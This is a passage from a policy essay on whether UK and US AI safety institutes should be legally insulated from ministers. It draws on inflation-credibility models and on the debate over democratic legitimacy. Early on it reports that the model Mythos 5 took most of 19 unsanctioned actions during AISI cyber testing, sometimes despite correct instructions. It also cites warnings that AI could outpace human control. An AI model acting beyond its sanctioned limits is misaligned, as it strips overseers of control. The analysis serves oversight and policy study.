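Leung's departure from her technical post, eight weeks after the incident, is the only fact that might suggest otherwise. Governments do sometimes ease people out by giving them a more senior title and fewer responsibilities. But the announcement gave a personal reason, Burnham and Narayan both praised her, and no published account connects her move with the incident.

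The model, Mythos 5, is a better candidate for scapegoat because it cannot defend itself and blaming it suits the testers, just as blaming the testers would suit Anthropic. Civil Service World, a magazine for officials, wrote in its headline summary that the companies' models "went rogue" (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*).

AISI ran Mythos 5 43 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 35 times in the same exercise. Nearly all the misconduct came from Mythos 5, which suggests that the set-up alone does not explain it. This evidence is weaker than the count of 19 actions implies, because most of them belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. But AISI also reported that models sometimes behaved this way even when they had correct instructions. In October it published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5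 had acted as it did.

On this evidence, AISI gave a fair account of the shared fault, and nobody in government made the institute a scapegoat. But this was an easy case, because no one lost money or data and no minister had a decision of their own to protect.

### The directors' letter of 29 November

On Friday 27 November 2026 a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits. On Saturday Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated Sunday and signed by the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell. On Monday afternoon Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. His office issued a press release at 15:14 and put the full four-page letter online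 ten minutes later. AISI also posted the letter on its own website that day.

Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the directors' warning. They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They had "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Their last point was that clear proof of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". They supported the warning with measurements. AISI had found that the length of cyber task that AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months, with later models improving faster still (Woollacott,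 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*).

#### Whether Burnham asked for it

No published account settles whether Burnham or his staff requested the letter. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that he asked AISI to publish the letter, which had "briefed him on the growing risks", but not whose idea it was to write it. Burnham told the committee that the letter "came in yesterday, actually".

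The timing makes a request likely, or at least an understanding between the two sides. It is seldom by chance that directors of a research institute write to a prime minister on a Sunday, the day before he faces MPs. Burnham also had a package ready on Monday: a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair, four principles for international agreement, and a name, the "Manchester Compact", for the deal he hopes to reach when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Officials could hardly have put all that together overnight, so the letter cannot have been the reason for the policy.

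A request would not have been improper. Prime ministers often ask for written advice, and a public letter is better than a private conversation. The request would be a problem if it had also shaped the letter's conclusion, but outsiders have no evidence either way.

#### Advice or cover

Burnham had other reasons for his decision, so the letter could have served as cover. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and the attack on the DWP had just embarrassed the government. A warning about self-improving machines makes a ministry's failed defences look like part of a worldwide problem. But the passages Burnham read out were about how AI companies build their models, and they did not explain how the attackers got into the DWP.

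The case for reading the letter as open advice is stronger. Burnham told MPs that his intervention had come from conversations with AI companies, other leaders and AISI, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. If AISI had been giving him the same warning for some time, the letter recorded a reason he already had. It also contained things that an anxious government might have preferred to leave out, such as the statement that nobody can show that current safety techniques will be adequate, which could lead readers to ask why Britain still has no law on the subject. The government published the whole text, so readers could compare it with the speech.

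Burnham kept the uncertainty when he was quoting. In the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he reads out two passages that both contain the words "highly uncertain". The uncertainty began to disappear as soon as he turned to his own words.

| Version | On AI that builds better AI without people |
|---|---|
| The directors' letter | How far this goes is "highly uncertain", including whether it is possible |
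| Burnham's comment to MPs | The prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" |
| His office's press release | "It looks like we could be approaching" such a moment; "highly uncertain" appears nowhere |
| Reuters | The letter itself said that the prospect had "come a lot closer" |

The last row shows a mistake by Reuters. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) treated Burnham's comment as part of the quotation. He had read the letter aloud, added a sentence of his own, and then resumed reading, so a listener could easily have lost track. The article therefore attributed a firmer view to the institute than it had expressed, though no one needed to distort anything for that to happen. Reuters did keep the "highly uncertain" in the second passage, as did Self.

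The directors' doubt was also somewhat useful to the government. They argued that proof might arrive too late, which is a sound reason to prepare early but also lets a minister treat the lack of proof as a reason to act. The exact wording of the doubt therefore matters more, because a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell how much of the case rests on evidence and how much on caution.

AISI had interests of its own. Burnham offered its expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and his office announced that it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. The latest Budget allocated another £500 million to a group of programmes that includes testing advanced AI. An institute that gains work and prominence when the danger looks greater has a reason to stress the danger, even if its staff are sincere. Nothing suggests that this incentive changed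 the letter, and AISI had been publishing rising capability scores long before Burnham took office.

The letter looks like genuine advice that Burnham's office, probably with AISI's knowledge, timed for political effect. The American order, by contrast, was to stop publishing reports, but in both countries officials close to the head of government decided when a technical body's work would appear. An office able to request a letter's publication within a day could use the same influence to delay the next one.

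### What rests on law and what on custom

AISI has no legal safeguard of its own. No Act of Parliament creates it, fixes its director's term, gives it a separate budget or entitles it to publish. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants independent checks on what companies claim about their models, but none of the ten gaps it lists concerns protecting AISI from ministers.

AISI's staff have the general protections of civil servants. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires a civil service code that obliges officials to act with honesty, objectivity and impartiality, and requires most appointments to be made on merit after open competition. A minister who told AISI scientists to falsify a result would be asking them to breach the code. But the same Act requires officials to serve the government of the day, and it gives them no right to publish or to contradict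 a minister who quotes them loosely. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone ask for AISI's documents, but its exemptions for national security and government policymaking would cover much of what AISI writes.

The rest of AISI's independence depends on custom. It publishes evaluations because it chooses to and ministers allow it, and it has never published most of them. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that when AISI had tested 22 models, it had published only two detailed evaluations. It disclosed the July incident though no law required it to, and the committee lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among its ten gaps. Prime ministers from both main parties have supported AISI, and while that support lasts, it may be the institute's best protection.

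Scrutiny by Parliament also depends on custom. In July 2026 Liam Byrne, the chair of what was then the Business and Trade Committee, asked to meet AISI for an inquiry, and the request went unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away for their party conferences. On 7 September Byrne wrote to de Zoete, copying in Narayan, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). AISI gave evidence on 13 October, on a panel with senior government officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Under Cabinet Office guidance, civil servants who appear before committees speak for their ministers and under their direction. An MP who asks an AISI scientist whether the prime minister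 has overstated a finding may therefore get the government's answer rather than the scientist's own.

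## The case for legal insulation

Britain's AISI is free to publish only by custom, and officials in Washington could silence the American institute because no law prevented it. Advocates of legal insulation want a statute that gives the director a fixed term, allows dismissal only for cause (such as misconduct or incapacity), provides money that ministers cannot cut at will, and guarantees a right to publish. The best argument for these protections comes from economists' work on inflation, which shows that even a government that means what it says can gain by limiting its own power.

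### Why a sincere promise fails

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) describes the problem economists call time inconsistency. The plan that is best for a government today may stop being best once people have acted on it. The government then drops the plan, and people who foresee this never rely on it. Robert Barro and David Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) gives a version simple enough to work through by hand.

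Their government tries to make this loss as small as possible:

(a/2)x² − b(x − xᵉ)

Here x is inflation and xᵉ is the inflation the public expects when it agrees wages. The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. If prices rise faster than workers expected, labour becomes cheaper and employers hire more. The numbers a and b set how much each term matters.

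The government chooses inflation, x, after the public has formed its expectation. It raises inflation until the harm of a little more (ax) equals the benefit of a little more surprise (b), so it chooses x = b/a whatever the public expects. With a = 1 and b = 2, it chooses x = 2.

| Public expects | Government chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |

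If the public believes a government's promise of zero inflation, the government does better by breaking the promise (a loss of −2) than by keeping it (a loss of 0). The public can work this out, so it expects inflation of 2, and the government then delivers 2 because keeping inflation at zero would mean a loss of 4. Everyone ends up with a loss of 2 when a loss of 0 was possible. The government would be better off if a law took the choice away from it.

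Barro and Gordon also asked whether reputation could replace a law. Suppose a government that breaks its promise loses the public's trust for one period and then regains it. By breaking a promise of zero inflation, the government gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period, so it will break the promise if it cares even slightly less about the next period than about this one. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q), where q, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to the next period. With q = 0.9, that is about 0.1, which is nearly as good as a law. With q = 0.5, as might be true of a government close to an election, it is about 0.67.

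### Understated risk in place of inflation

Now let x be the amount by which a government understates a risk from AI, and xᵉ the understatement that the public expects. The benefit of surprise becomes that of undeserved calm, in which companies invest, a hospital contract goes ahead, and ministers avoid awkward questions. The harm falls on people who prepare for less danger than there is. This is only an illustration. Nobody has estimated a or b for AI, and there is no known case in the American or British record of officials changing a finding.

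Suppose a model's true risk is 5 on some agreed scale, and the government reports 3. If the public expects the government to understate risk by 2, it adds 2 and concludes that the risk is 5, so the government has gained nothing. The next model is fairly safe, with a risk of 1, and this time the government reports 1. The public adds 2 again and concludes that the risk is 3. This is the last row of the table, where the government reports honestly but the public overestimates the risk because it still expects understatement.

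The real situation is probably worse, because the public does not know how much to add to the reported risk. If a government understates risk by 4 points when a large investment is at stake and reports it accurately otherwise, and outsiders cannot tell which case applies, a reported risk of 1 may mean 1 or 5. A hospital manager or a foreign government then cannot rely on the report, even if most reports are honest.

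Reputation is also weaker protection for AI safety than for inflation policy. Statistical offices publish price figures every month, so the public soon learns of a broken promise on inflation, but an understated AI risk may come to light only after an accident, or never. A government that expects to be caught late, if at all, behaves like one with a low q. In this respect, the case for a law is stronger for an AI safety institute than for a central bank.

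### An institute is not a central bank

The comparison with central banks also fails in another way. An independent central bank can deliver low inflation itself because it sets interest rates, but a safety institute only reports its findings. Ministers can still permit a dangerous release, quote a report loosely or ignore it, as American officials seem to have ignored CAISI's tests of Mythos and Fable. A statute can ensure only that the institute produces findings ministers did not shape, and that the public can compare those findings with what ministers say.

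Legal insulation is still worth something for a body that only reports, and legislators have provided it before. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces Britain's official economic forecasts and has no power over taxes or spending. Chancellors used to publish their own department's forecasts, and outsiders suspected them of choosing flattering numbers. An Act of Parliament has left the forecasts to the Office's judgement since 2011, and a Chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair.

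A central bank also has a target that anyone can measure. If inflation is 6% and the target is 2%, the public can see that the bank has missed it. Nobody can observe the "true risk" of a model in this way, so an insulated institute that became careless or alarmist would be hard to catch. Outsiders can check some of its findings by testing a model's abilities once it is on sale, but they can't check its judgement of how much those abilities matter. The lack of a target is therefore an argument both for and against insulation, since it makes it harder to see when a minister has slanted the institute's findings and harder to hold an independent institute to account.

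In Barro and Gordon's model, the government always wants more inflation than the public expects, but a government may be tempted to misstate AI risk in either direction. It may want to understate the risk of a model it has promised to buy, and to overstate the risk of one made by a foreign rival or a company it dislikes. When it wants to overstate the risk, b is negative in the formula, the government chooses x = −2, and the public learns to ignore warnings. The four protections still work because they safeguard the finding rather than a particular level of caution.

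A law that protects an institute from ministers does not make it independent of companies. Even with a secure budget and a protected director, the institute would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models unless the law also gave it the power to require that access.

### Appointing someone who may disagree

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that the government should appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. If the banker's weight on inflation, a, is 4 instead of 1, the banker chooses an inflation rate, x, of 0.5, and the public expects 0.5. The loss, measured by the government's own preferences, falls from 2 to 0.125. Rogoff also found that the extra weight should be large but not infinite, because a banker who cared only about inflation would respond badly to an oil shock.

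An institute benefits from a director who cares more about accuracy than the minister does, but not so much about publishing that the institute prints instructions for attackers. Appointing such a person achieves little if the minister can remove them when an unwelcome report is due, because outsiders will expect the minister to do so. The director therefore needs a fixed term and protection from dismissal without cause. The American institute lost one chosen director in April 2026 and the next in July.

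American law may limit how far an institute's director can be protected from being fired. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that barred the president from firing the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a financial regulator, without cause. An institute that only tests and reports has a stronger case for such a rule, because its director would exercise much less of the president's power.

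In *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argues that how independent a body should be depends on why the government delegates to it. If a government wants expertise or wants to save time, it should pick a body that shares its aims and keep control of it. If it wants others to believe in a long-term commitment, the body must be able to disagree with it, because a delegate who takes orders doesn't make the commitment more credible. Majone compares this second kind of body to a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit and does not answer to its former owner. He argues that elected governments need trustees because their time horizons are short and no majority can bind the next one.

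An institute that writes only for its minister does not need legal insulation. But AISI and the American institute also write for the public, foreign governments and the companies whose models they test, and those readers have to wonder whether they are reading the institute's view or the minister's. The advocates' case looks strong here, because an institute becomes less useful as a minister's agent the more people it is meant to convince. A statute cannot guarantee independence, and even central banks with legal independence have had to resist presidents and ministers. But it does mean that a government needs a vote in the legislature to do what it could otherwise do with a telephone call.

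### What the American bills would protect

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), from Republican Representative Jay Obernolte, has gone further than any other bill towards giving the American institute a legal basis. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026. Like every pending bill, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. In February 2026, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which MeriTalk says would also write the institute into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version of that bill in 2024.

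In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan also published a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They had not introduced it by July, when Transformer reported that its provisions overriding state AI laws had left it almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

| Protection | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act |
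|---|---|---|
| Director's term | None; the commerce secretary appoints | None; the commerce secretary appoints |
| Dismissal only for cause | No | No |
| Money | Up to $20 million a year, subject to annual votes | Up to $100 million a year, subject to annual votes, plus a separate fund of fees |
| Right to publish | The director "may" publish evaluations | Only summaries of outside audits |
| Place in White House AI discussions | Yes | Yes |
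| Expiry | After 5 years | After 3 years |

Neither bill contains the two protections that are most important under the theory. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text of the first bill, requires the director to be qualified but sets no term and no limit on dismissal. Under both bills, the commerce secretary also appoints the staff.

The publication clause in H.R. 9363 is stronger than it looks because it leaves the decision to publish to the director rather than the secretary or the White House. An official who told the institute to stop publishing would be interfering with a power that Congress had given the director. But the official could still replace the director. Publications must also go through NIST's internal review where practicable, which could either serve as a scientific check or hold up reports.

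Companies may also have a veto over publication. Both bills forbid the institute to publish information a company has provided unless the company agrees. Neither specifies whether this covers test results from a model the company has lent. If it does, the institute's right to publish would be strongest for Chinese open-weight models, which it can download without anyone's permission, and weakest for models lent by American companies.

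H.R. 9363 authorizes funding, which sets how much Congress may spend, but each year's spending bill sets the actual amount. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported going above $20 million, according to Roll Call (2026). Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million, then withdrew it.

The larger draft comes closer to protecting the institute's funding. It would let the director charge fees to the biggest AI developers and to licensed auditors of their models, and spend the proceeds without a further vote in Congress. The institute would depend less on politicians, and developers could not withhold money to punish a bad report because the fees would be compulsory. But the secretary could dismiss the director, who would set the fees. The draft would also have the institute license and discipline the auditors, which would make it partly a regulator.

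Transformer argues that codifying the institute would help to insulate it from political influence and stop a hostile administration from abolishing it. The second claim is right, because no secretary could abolish or rename a centre that Congress had established by name. The first is doubtful, because H.R. 9363 would have prevented few of the events of 2026. The administration could still have dropped Collin Burns, moved senior staff to the White House, and left the director's post empty after Chris Fall, since the bill's three-month deadline applies only to the first appointment.

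The bill would have made a difference in the decisions on Mythos and Fable, which officials seem to have made without the institute. It requires the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and it lets the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Being included doesn't guarantee influence, but this clause addresses the institute's exclusion more directly than anything else in the bill.

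### What British ministers promised

Britain made bolder but vaguer promises. In November 2024 Peter Kyle said his planned AI bill, which was to make AISI an arm's-length body, would give the institute "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens", according to *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, Slashdot's repost of a Financial Times report. He repeated the plan to MPs in December (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*).

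In its response to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the UK government promised AISI a "statutory footing" to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, and said a consultation would follow shortly (summarised in SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*).

Making the institute an arm's-length body and giving it a statutory footing are different promises. In British usage, an arm's-length body can be anything from an executive agency, which legally remains part of its department, to a corporation with its own Act. A statutory footing requires a law, but one that only recognises the institute's existence would be enough. Ministers have published no draft, so it is unclear whether they intended to include fixed terms, a protected budget or a right to publish.

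The bill never came. In May 2026 an MP asked a minister how the government would move beyond voluntary agreements, and the minister first pointed to regulations that already applied, according to Westminster Brief.

Kyle's pledge is a small example of time inconsistency. A promise to give up control later is attractive while it wins the government praise, but less so when the government has to give up that control. Ordinary politics explains the delay at least as well, because the pledge was in the same bill as binding rules for AI companies, and Kyle left the department before he could deliver either.

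### The danger of freezing a bad mandate

Setting up an institute by statute makes any mistakes in its design harder to correct. *Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021), a study of how governments should build institutions for AI, warns that new institutions are hard to change and that early choices constrain later ones. It adds that experts disagree too much about how AI will develop for anyone to know what kind of governance it will need.

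The institutes' short history supports her argument. A British law passed in 2023 would probably have required AISI to test for bias and discrimination, work that ministers had dropped from its remit by 2025. An American law passed in 2025 might have limited the US institute to "demonstrable risks" just before AISI's directors began warning of dangers that may not be proven until it is too late. Either mandate could have become law, including the one a given reader opposes.

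The best approach is to put the institute's protections in statute but leave out the list of risks it studies. Under British law, the Chancellor sets the Bank of England's inflation target in a published letter, and the Bank decides how to meet it. Ministers could likewise tell an institute publicly which risks to study, but have no say over its findings. They could still steer it away from an awkward subject, but only through a signed public instruction.

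H.R. 9363 goes partway. It tasks the institute with measuring AI risks "including" those to national and economic security, which leaves room for others, and it lets the director evaluate any relevant system. But the definition of the systems it mainly covers must be coordinated with the White House science office and the director of national intelligence, so officials could narrow the mandate without going back to Congress. In committee, members also added standards for AI agents, research on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) and the tracking of AI that does AI research by itself. But amending an Act is much harder than adding duties to a bill in committee, and Congress might not return to the subject for years.

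Both American proposals address the problem with an expiry date, which weakens the commitment a statute is supposed to provide. As the date approaches, the institute needs a majority in Congress and the president's signature to survive, so its director has a reason to avoid offending Congress or the president. A law could avoid this conflict by setting an expiry date for the institute's duties but not for its protections.

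Any rule that allows dismissal only for cause will also protect a director who is honest but has poor judgement, and the public would have to put up with that director until the term ended. AI can change a lot in five years, so a term of perhaps three or four years would suit an institute better than the longer terms common in central banking.

Stix's argument about early choices also applies to governments that decide not to legislate. She writes that deciding not to create an institution has lasting effects, and that governments facing sudden change tend to use existing bodies and legal texts because that is quicker than creating new ones. If a serious AI accident happened next year, ministers in London and Washington would turn to the institutes they have now, under their present terms.

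## The case for ministerial control

People who want ministers to keep control of AI safety institutes make two separate arguments. The first is that an institute close to the head of government has more influence: it hears more, gets more money and changes more decisions. The second is that ministers have democratic legitimacy because voters can remove them, which voters can't do to scientists, so ministers should be in charge even if that makes the institute less effective. Evidence of what institutes have achieved can support or weaken the first argument, but not the second.

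### Influence through closeness

Much of what an institute needs to know is never public, and an institute close to ministers is better placed to learn it. Suppose a ministry plans to let AI agents handle benefit claims. If the institute's director attends the meetings where the plan is discussed, its staff can test the agents on forged documents before anyone signs a contract. Otherwise the institute learns of the plan only after the ministry has signed, and its report then embarrasses a minister who has already committed. Working closely with ministers also helps staff to see what intelligence agencies know about attackers, and gives the institute an ally when ministers divide up the budget.

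In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) described itself as being "in the heart of the UK government" and listed benefits including the backing of the prime minister's office and priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), ministers promised to put AI "at the very centre of government" through a new taskforce under Lord Vallance. Transformer judges that AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart, citing its contribution to regulation and its work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

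In Washington, a White House official used the same argument to explain the plan to move three senior CAISI officials into the White House, according to Reuters. It also underlies the hope, reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), that closeness to the White House could bring the institute prominence and money. The hope for money has some support. Michael Kratsios, one of the two White House officials the three would report to, has told lawmakers that the institute would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But only Congress can raise the appropriation, and it has not done so.

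An adviser can work closely with a minister and still disagree with them. In *Unelected Power*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Paul Tucker (2018) quotes Field Marshal Alan Brooke, Britain's top soldier, after a row with Winston Churchill in 1944. Brooke said that if he ever claimed to agree with Churchill when he did not, Churchill should get rid of him, because he would be no more use. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, contrasts such soldiers with central bankers, who have secure jobs and may therefore repeat their advice in public if it concerns their mandate. AI safety institutes have to advise ministers in private and also speak publicly, but without that job security. Brooke needed only Churchill to believe him, but an institute also needs to convince hospitals, companies and foreign governments, who cannot hear what its director says in private.

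### How far the record supports the influence argument

The argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on comparing two institutes that differ in many other ways. AISI is much larger and better funded than the American institute, so it would probably find more vulnerabilities wherever it sat in government. The two countries also have different systems of government. A British prime minister can usually count on a majority in Parliament and can reorganise departments quickly, while an American president shares control of agencies' funding and legal duties with Congress. Transformer itself warns that copying the British model may not work in the United States.

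The timing also weakens the argument. AISI gained most of its advantages while it was part of a science ministry, and it was still there when it claimed to be in the heart of government. It did have a personal link to the prime minister through Jade Leung's double role. The British record is therefore better evidence for having a trusted person near the prime minister than for moving the whole institute. Causation may also run the other way, since prime ministers are more likely to draw close to a body that is already good at its job.

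Andy Burnham's appearance before MPs on 30 November is the best evidence of AISI's influence, because he named the institute as one source of his intervention. But the transcript Byrne published shows that Burnham also said people in the AI companies had told him governments needed to step in. He said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, which might have moved any prime minister. Byrne's committee is outside the prime minister's circle and part of its job is to criticise him, yet Byrne said it had set out many of Burnham's principles two weeks earlier.

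The American record is less encouraging. Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had apparently been co-managing the institute since April, yet in June the administration bypassed it over Mythos and Fable. Supporters of ministerial control could reply that co-management did not bring the institute close enough to the administration, and that the move announced in October was meant to fix this, though it is too early to tell whether it will.

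But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), written in the middle of the June dispute, shows the risk of relying on closeness to officials in that White House. When Amazon worried about the safety of Anthropic's models, it dealt with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although testing AI was not directly his responsibility. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour until the export controls on Anthropic restored his standing. David Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan was about to leave. Cairncross was in a worsening dispute with Bessent and was losing his head of policy. Influence depended on whom the president's circle trusted that month, so an institute that ties itself to one official may lose its influence when that official does.

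### Why voters should be able to remove whoever decides

The democratic legitimacy argument does not depend on any of this evidence. It can be set out in six steps:

1. Any decision about a risky model trades harm to some people against benefits to others. A model that finds security flaws helps the hospital that repairs them and the gang that exploits them.
2. No test can settle that trade. Two people who accept the same scores can disagree about whether the company should release the model.
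3. In a democracy, voters must be able to remove the people who settle such disagreements for everyone.
4. Voters cannot remove the staff of a legally insulated institute, and ministers cannot do it for them.
5. An insulated institute should therefore not make these decisions.
6. Ministers should therefore control the institute.

Tucker makes the fullest case for the third and fourth steps. He argues that voters can despise a government without turning against the whole system because they can vote it out. Power held by people whom nobody can vote out may slowly wear away trust in that system. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, Tucker writes that legal checks on how officials use their power are necessary but cannot cure a democratic deficit.

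He also argues that the temptation to break promises is not enough to justify taking a decision away from elected politicians, because most of government faces that temptation. A government that promises low taxes on new factories, for example, will be tempted to raise them once the factories are built, yet democracies leave taxes to elected politicians.

The American constitutional version of the argument is often called the unitary executive theory. The Constitution gives the executive power to a president, whom the whole country elects. Under this theory, officials who test models for the Commerce Department use some of that power, so the president may direct them, and a tester who defies him breaks the link between voters and government. Tucker notes that the Supreme Court treats agencies as part of the executive branch but has let Congress protect some of their leaders from dismissal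 without cause. The Court has narrowed that exception since 2020.

On this theory, Cairncross could properly tell the institute to stop publishing if he was acting for the president. But the theory only establishes whose orders officials must follow, and a president could just as lawfully order his testers to publish everything they find. Voters can hardly punish a president for an order they never hear about, as would have happened in June if nobody had talked to a newspaper.

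The fourth step is also too strong, because voters elect legislators as well as presidents and ministers. A legislature can question an insulated institute, rewrite its mandate or abolish it. According to Tucker, Britain long resisted independent agencies because ministers were supposed to answer to Parliament for everything, and partly solved the problem by letting parliamentary committees question agency heads. Elected politicians may also disagree. Senator Ted Budd, who answers to voters too, wanted the American institute to resume publishing. A law can protect an institute from ministers and still leave it accountable to Parliament or Congress.

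### Tucker's tests for delegation

Tucker would allow an independent agency only after wide public debate and only if it meets seven tests, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from his book. He wrote the tests for bodies with real power, such as central banks, and the judgments below about AI safety institutes are not his.

| Tucker's test | An institute that decides which models companies may release | An institute that only measures and publishes |
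|---|---|---|
| Legislators can specify the goal | Fails: there is no agreed threshold for "too dangerous" | Partly passes: they can ask for accurate tests of named risks |
| Society's preferences are stable and concern a major cost | Fails: both founding governments changed their priorities within two years | Probably passes: hardly anyone openly wants false scores |
| Governments find it hard to commit to a settled policy | Passes | Passes |
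| The tools should work, and outside experts exist | Doubtful | Partly passes: experts exist but seldom get unreleased models |
| The body makes no big choices about values or about who gains and loses | Fails | Passes for results, fails for the choice of risks |
| Legislators can oversee it | Possible | Possible, if they can see the methods |
| Public esteem can hold its leaders to the goal | Possible | Probably passes: misreporting would ruin a scientist's name |

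Tucker thinks political control is sensible for tasks that cannot meet the tests, so he would very probably leave decisions about releases to politicians. He cites the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a case where Congress delegated too much. Money and Banking adds that consumer protection is intensely political and that nobody has settled how to judge the Bureau's performance. AI risk raises both problems. The draft Great American AI Act would have the institute license and discipline auditors, which would move it towards the kind of work that fails more of the tests.

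### Whether the argument reaches the measurements

The weak point in the legitimacy argument is the move from the fifth step to the sixth. Even if an institute should not make decisions, it may still be free to report. Tucker argues that expertise alone is no reason to give a body independent power, because an independent body could advise in public and leave the decision to a politician. AI safety institutes already do something close to this, but they are not independent.

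Winning an election gives a minister the right to decide whether Mythos's 3 takeovers in 10 attempts are too many, but not the right to change that number. The third step requires ministers to leave it alone, because voters cannot judge a minister for allowing a dangerous release if the minister can edit the test results.

Defenders of ministerial control can answer that publishing a finding is a form of power. If an institute announces just before a decision that a model helps people make biological weapons, the minister has almost no choice left, and unelected scientists have in effect decided. This is a fair complaint about timing, and a fixed publication schedule would mostly address it. But it is a poor reason to let ministers control the content, because a finding puts pressure on a minister only by persuading other people, including voters.

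Withholding a report on security grounds is a harder case because it means weighing the danger of publication against the public's need to know, and under the legitimacy argument that kind of judgement should be left to ministers. Tucker would let politicians overrule an independent agency only if a statute spells out the power and they tell the legislature and the public when they use it. The June order met neither condition.

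### Choosing what to measure

A better reply is that choosing what to test is already a political decision. In its June 2026 letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) praised CAISI for its leading role in showing publicly how capable the top Chinese models are compared with American ones. That comparison is useful, but somebody had to decide that it mattered more than, say, how readily American models help fraudsters. British ministers made a similar choice when they dropped bias from AISI's work. Science cannot determine which of these subjects deserves the money.

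Values also affect the test itself. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in twenty attempts. Testers who most fear missing a danger will report that the model can do it, while those who most fear a false alarm will call the success a fluke and ask for more attempts. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm each would do and who would bear it.

So the reply is right, and ministers have a good claim to choose the subjects an institute studies, though not to decide its findings. A minister can ask how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, but has no say in whether the gap is one month or eight.

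Ministers who choose what an institute studies can still control its findings if they see early results and then drop the question. Tucker wants agencies to publish the principles that will guide their discretion, and enough data for outsiders to check their work. An institute could likewise commit, before a test, to the number of attempts and the definition of success. Ministers could then object to the method before anyone knew whom the result would embarrass. AISI could give any details it needs to keep secret to a parliamentary committee and release them later.

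This works less well where there is nothing to count. When the directors of AISI told Burnham that AI might outpace human control, they were giving a judgement that they called highly uncertain, and other experts could reasonably have disagreed. Burnham was not entitled to decide what the directors' view was, but he could give it as much or as little weight as he liked, because how much to do about such a danger is a political question.

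## The case for answering to both science and politics

If ministers may choose what an institute studies but not what it finds, somebody has to decide which decisions belong to ministers and which to scientists. Supporters of boundary organizations think neither group should settle this alone. They want an institute that works between the two and answers to both, so that each can stop the other from taking over its decisions. The idea grew out of sociologists' research on how scientists describe their own profession.

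### How scientists draw the line

Philosophers have long tried to define what separates science from everything else. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) examines how scientists draw that line in practice, when money or authority depends on it. They describe science to the public in a way that sets it apart from whatever they are competing with at the time, which Gieryn called boundary-work.

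One of Gieryn's examples is the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who wanted public money and university places for science. Tyndall praised science as useful and tied to observable facts when he compared it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he compared it with engineering. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is all of these things.

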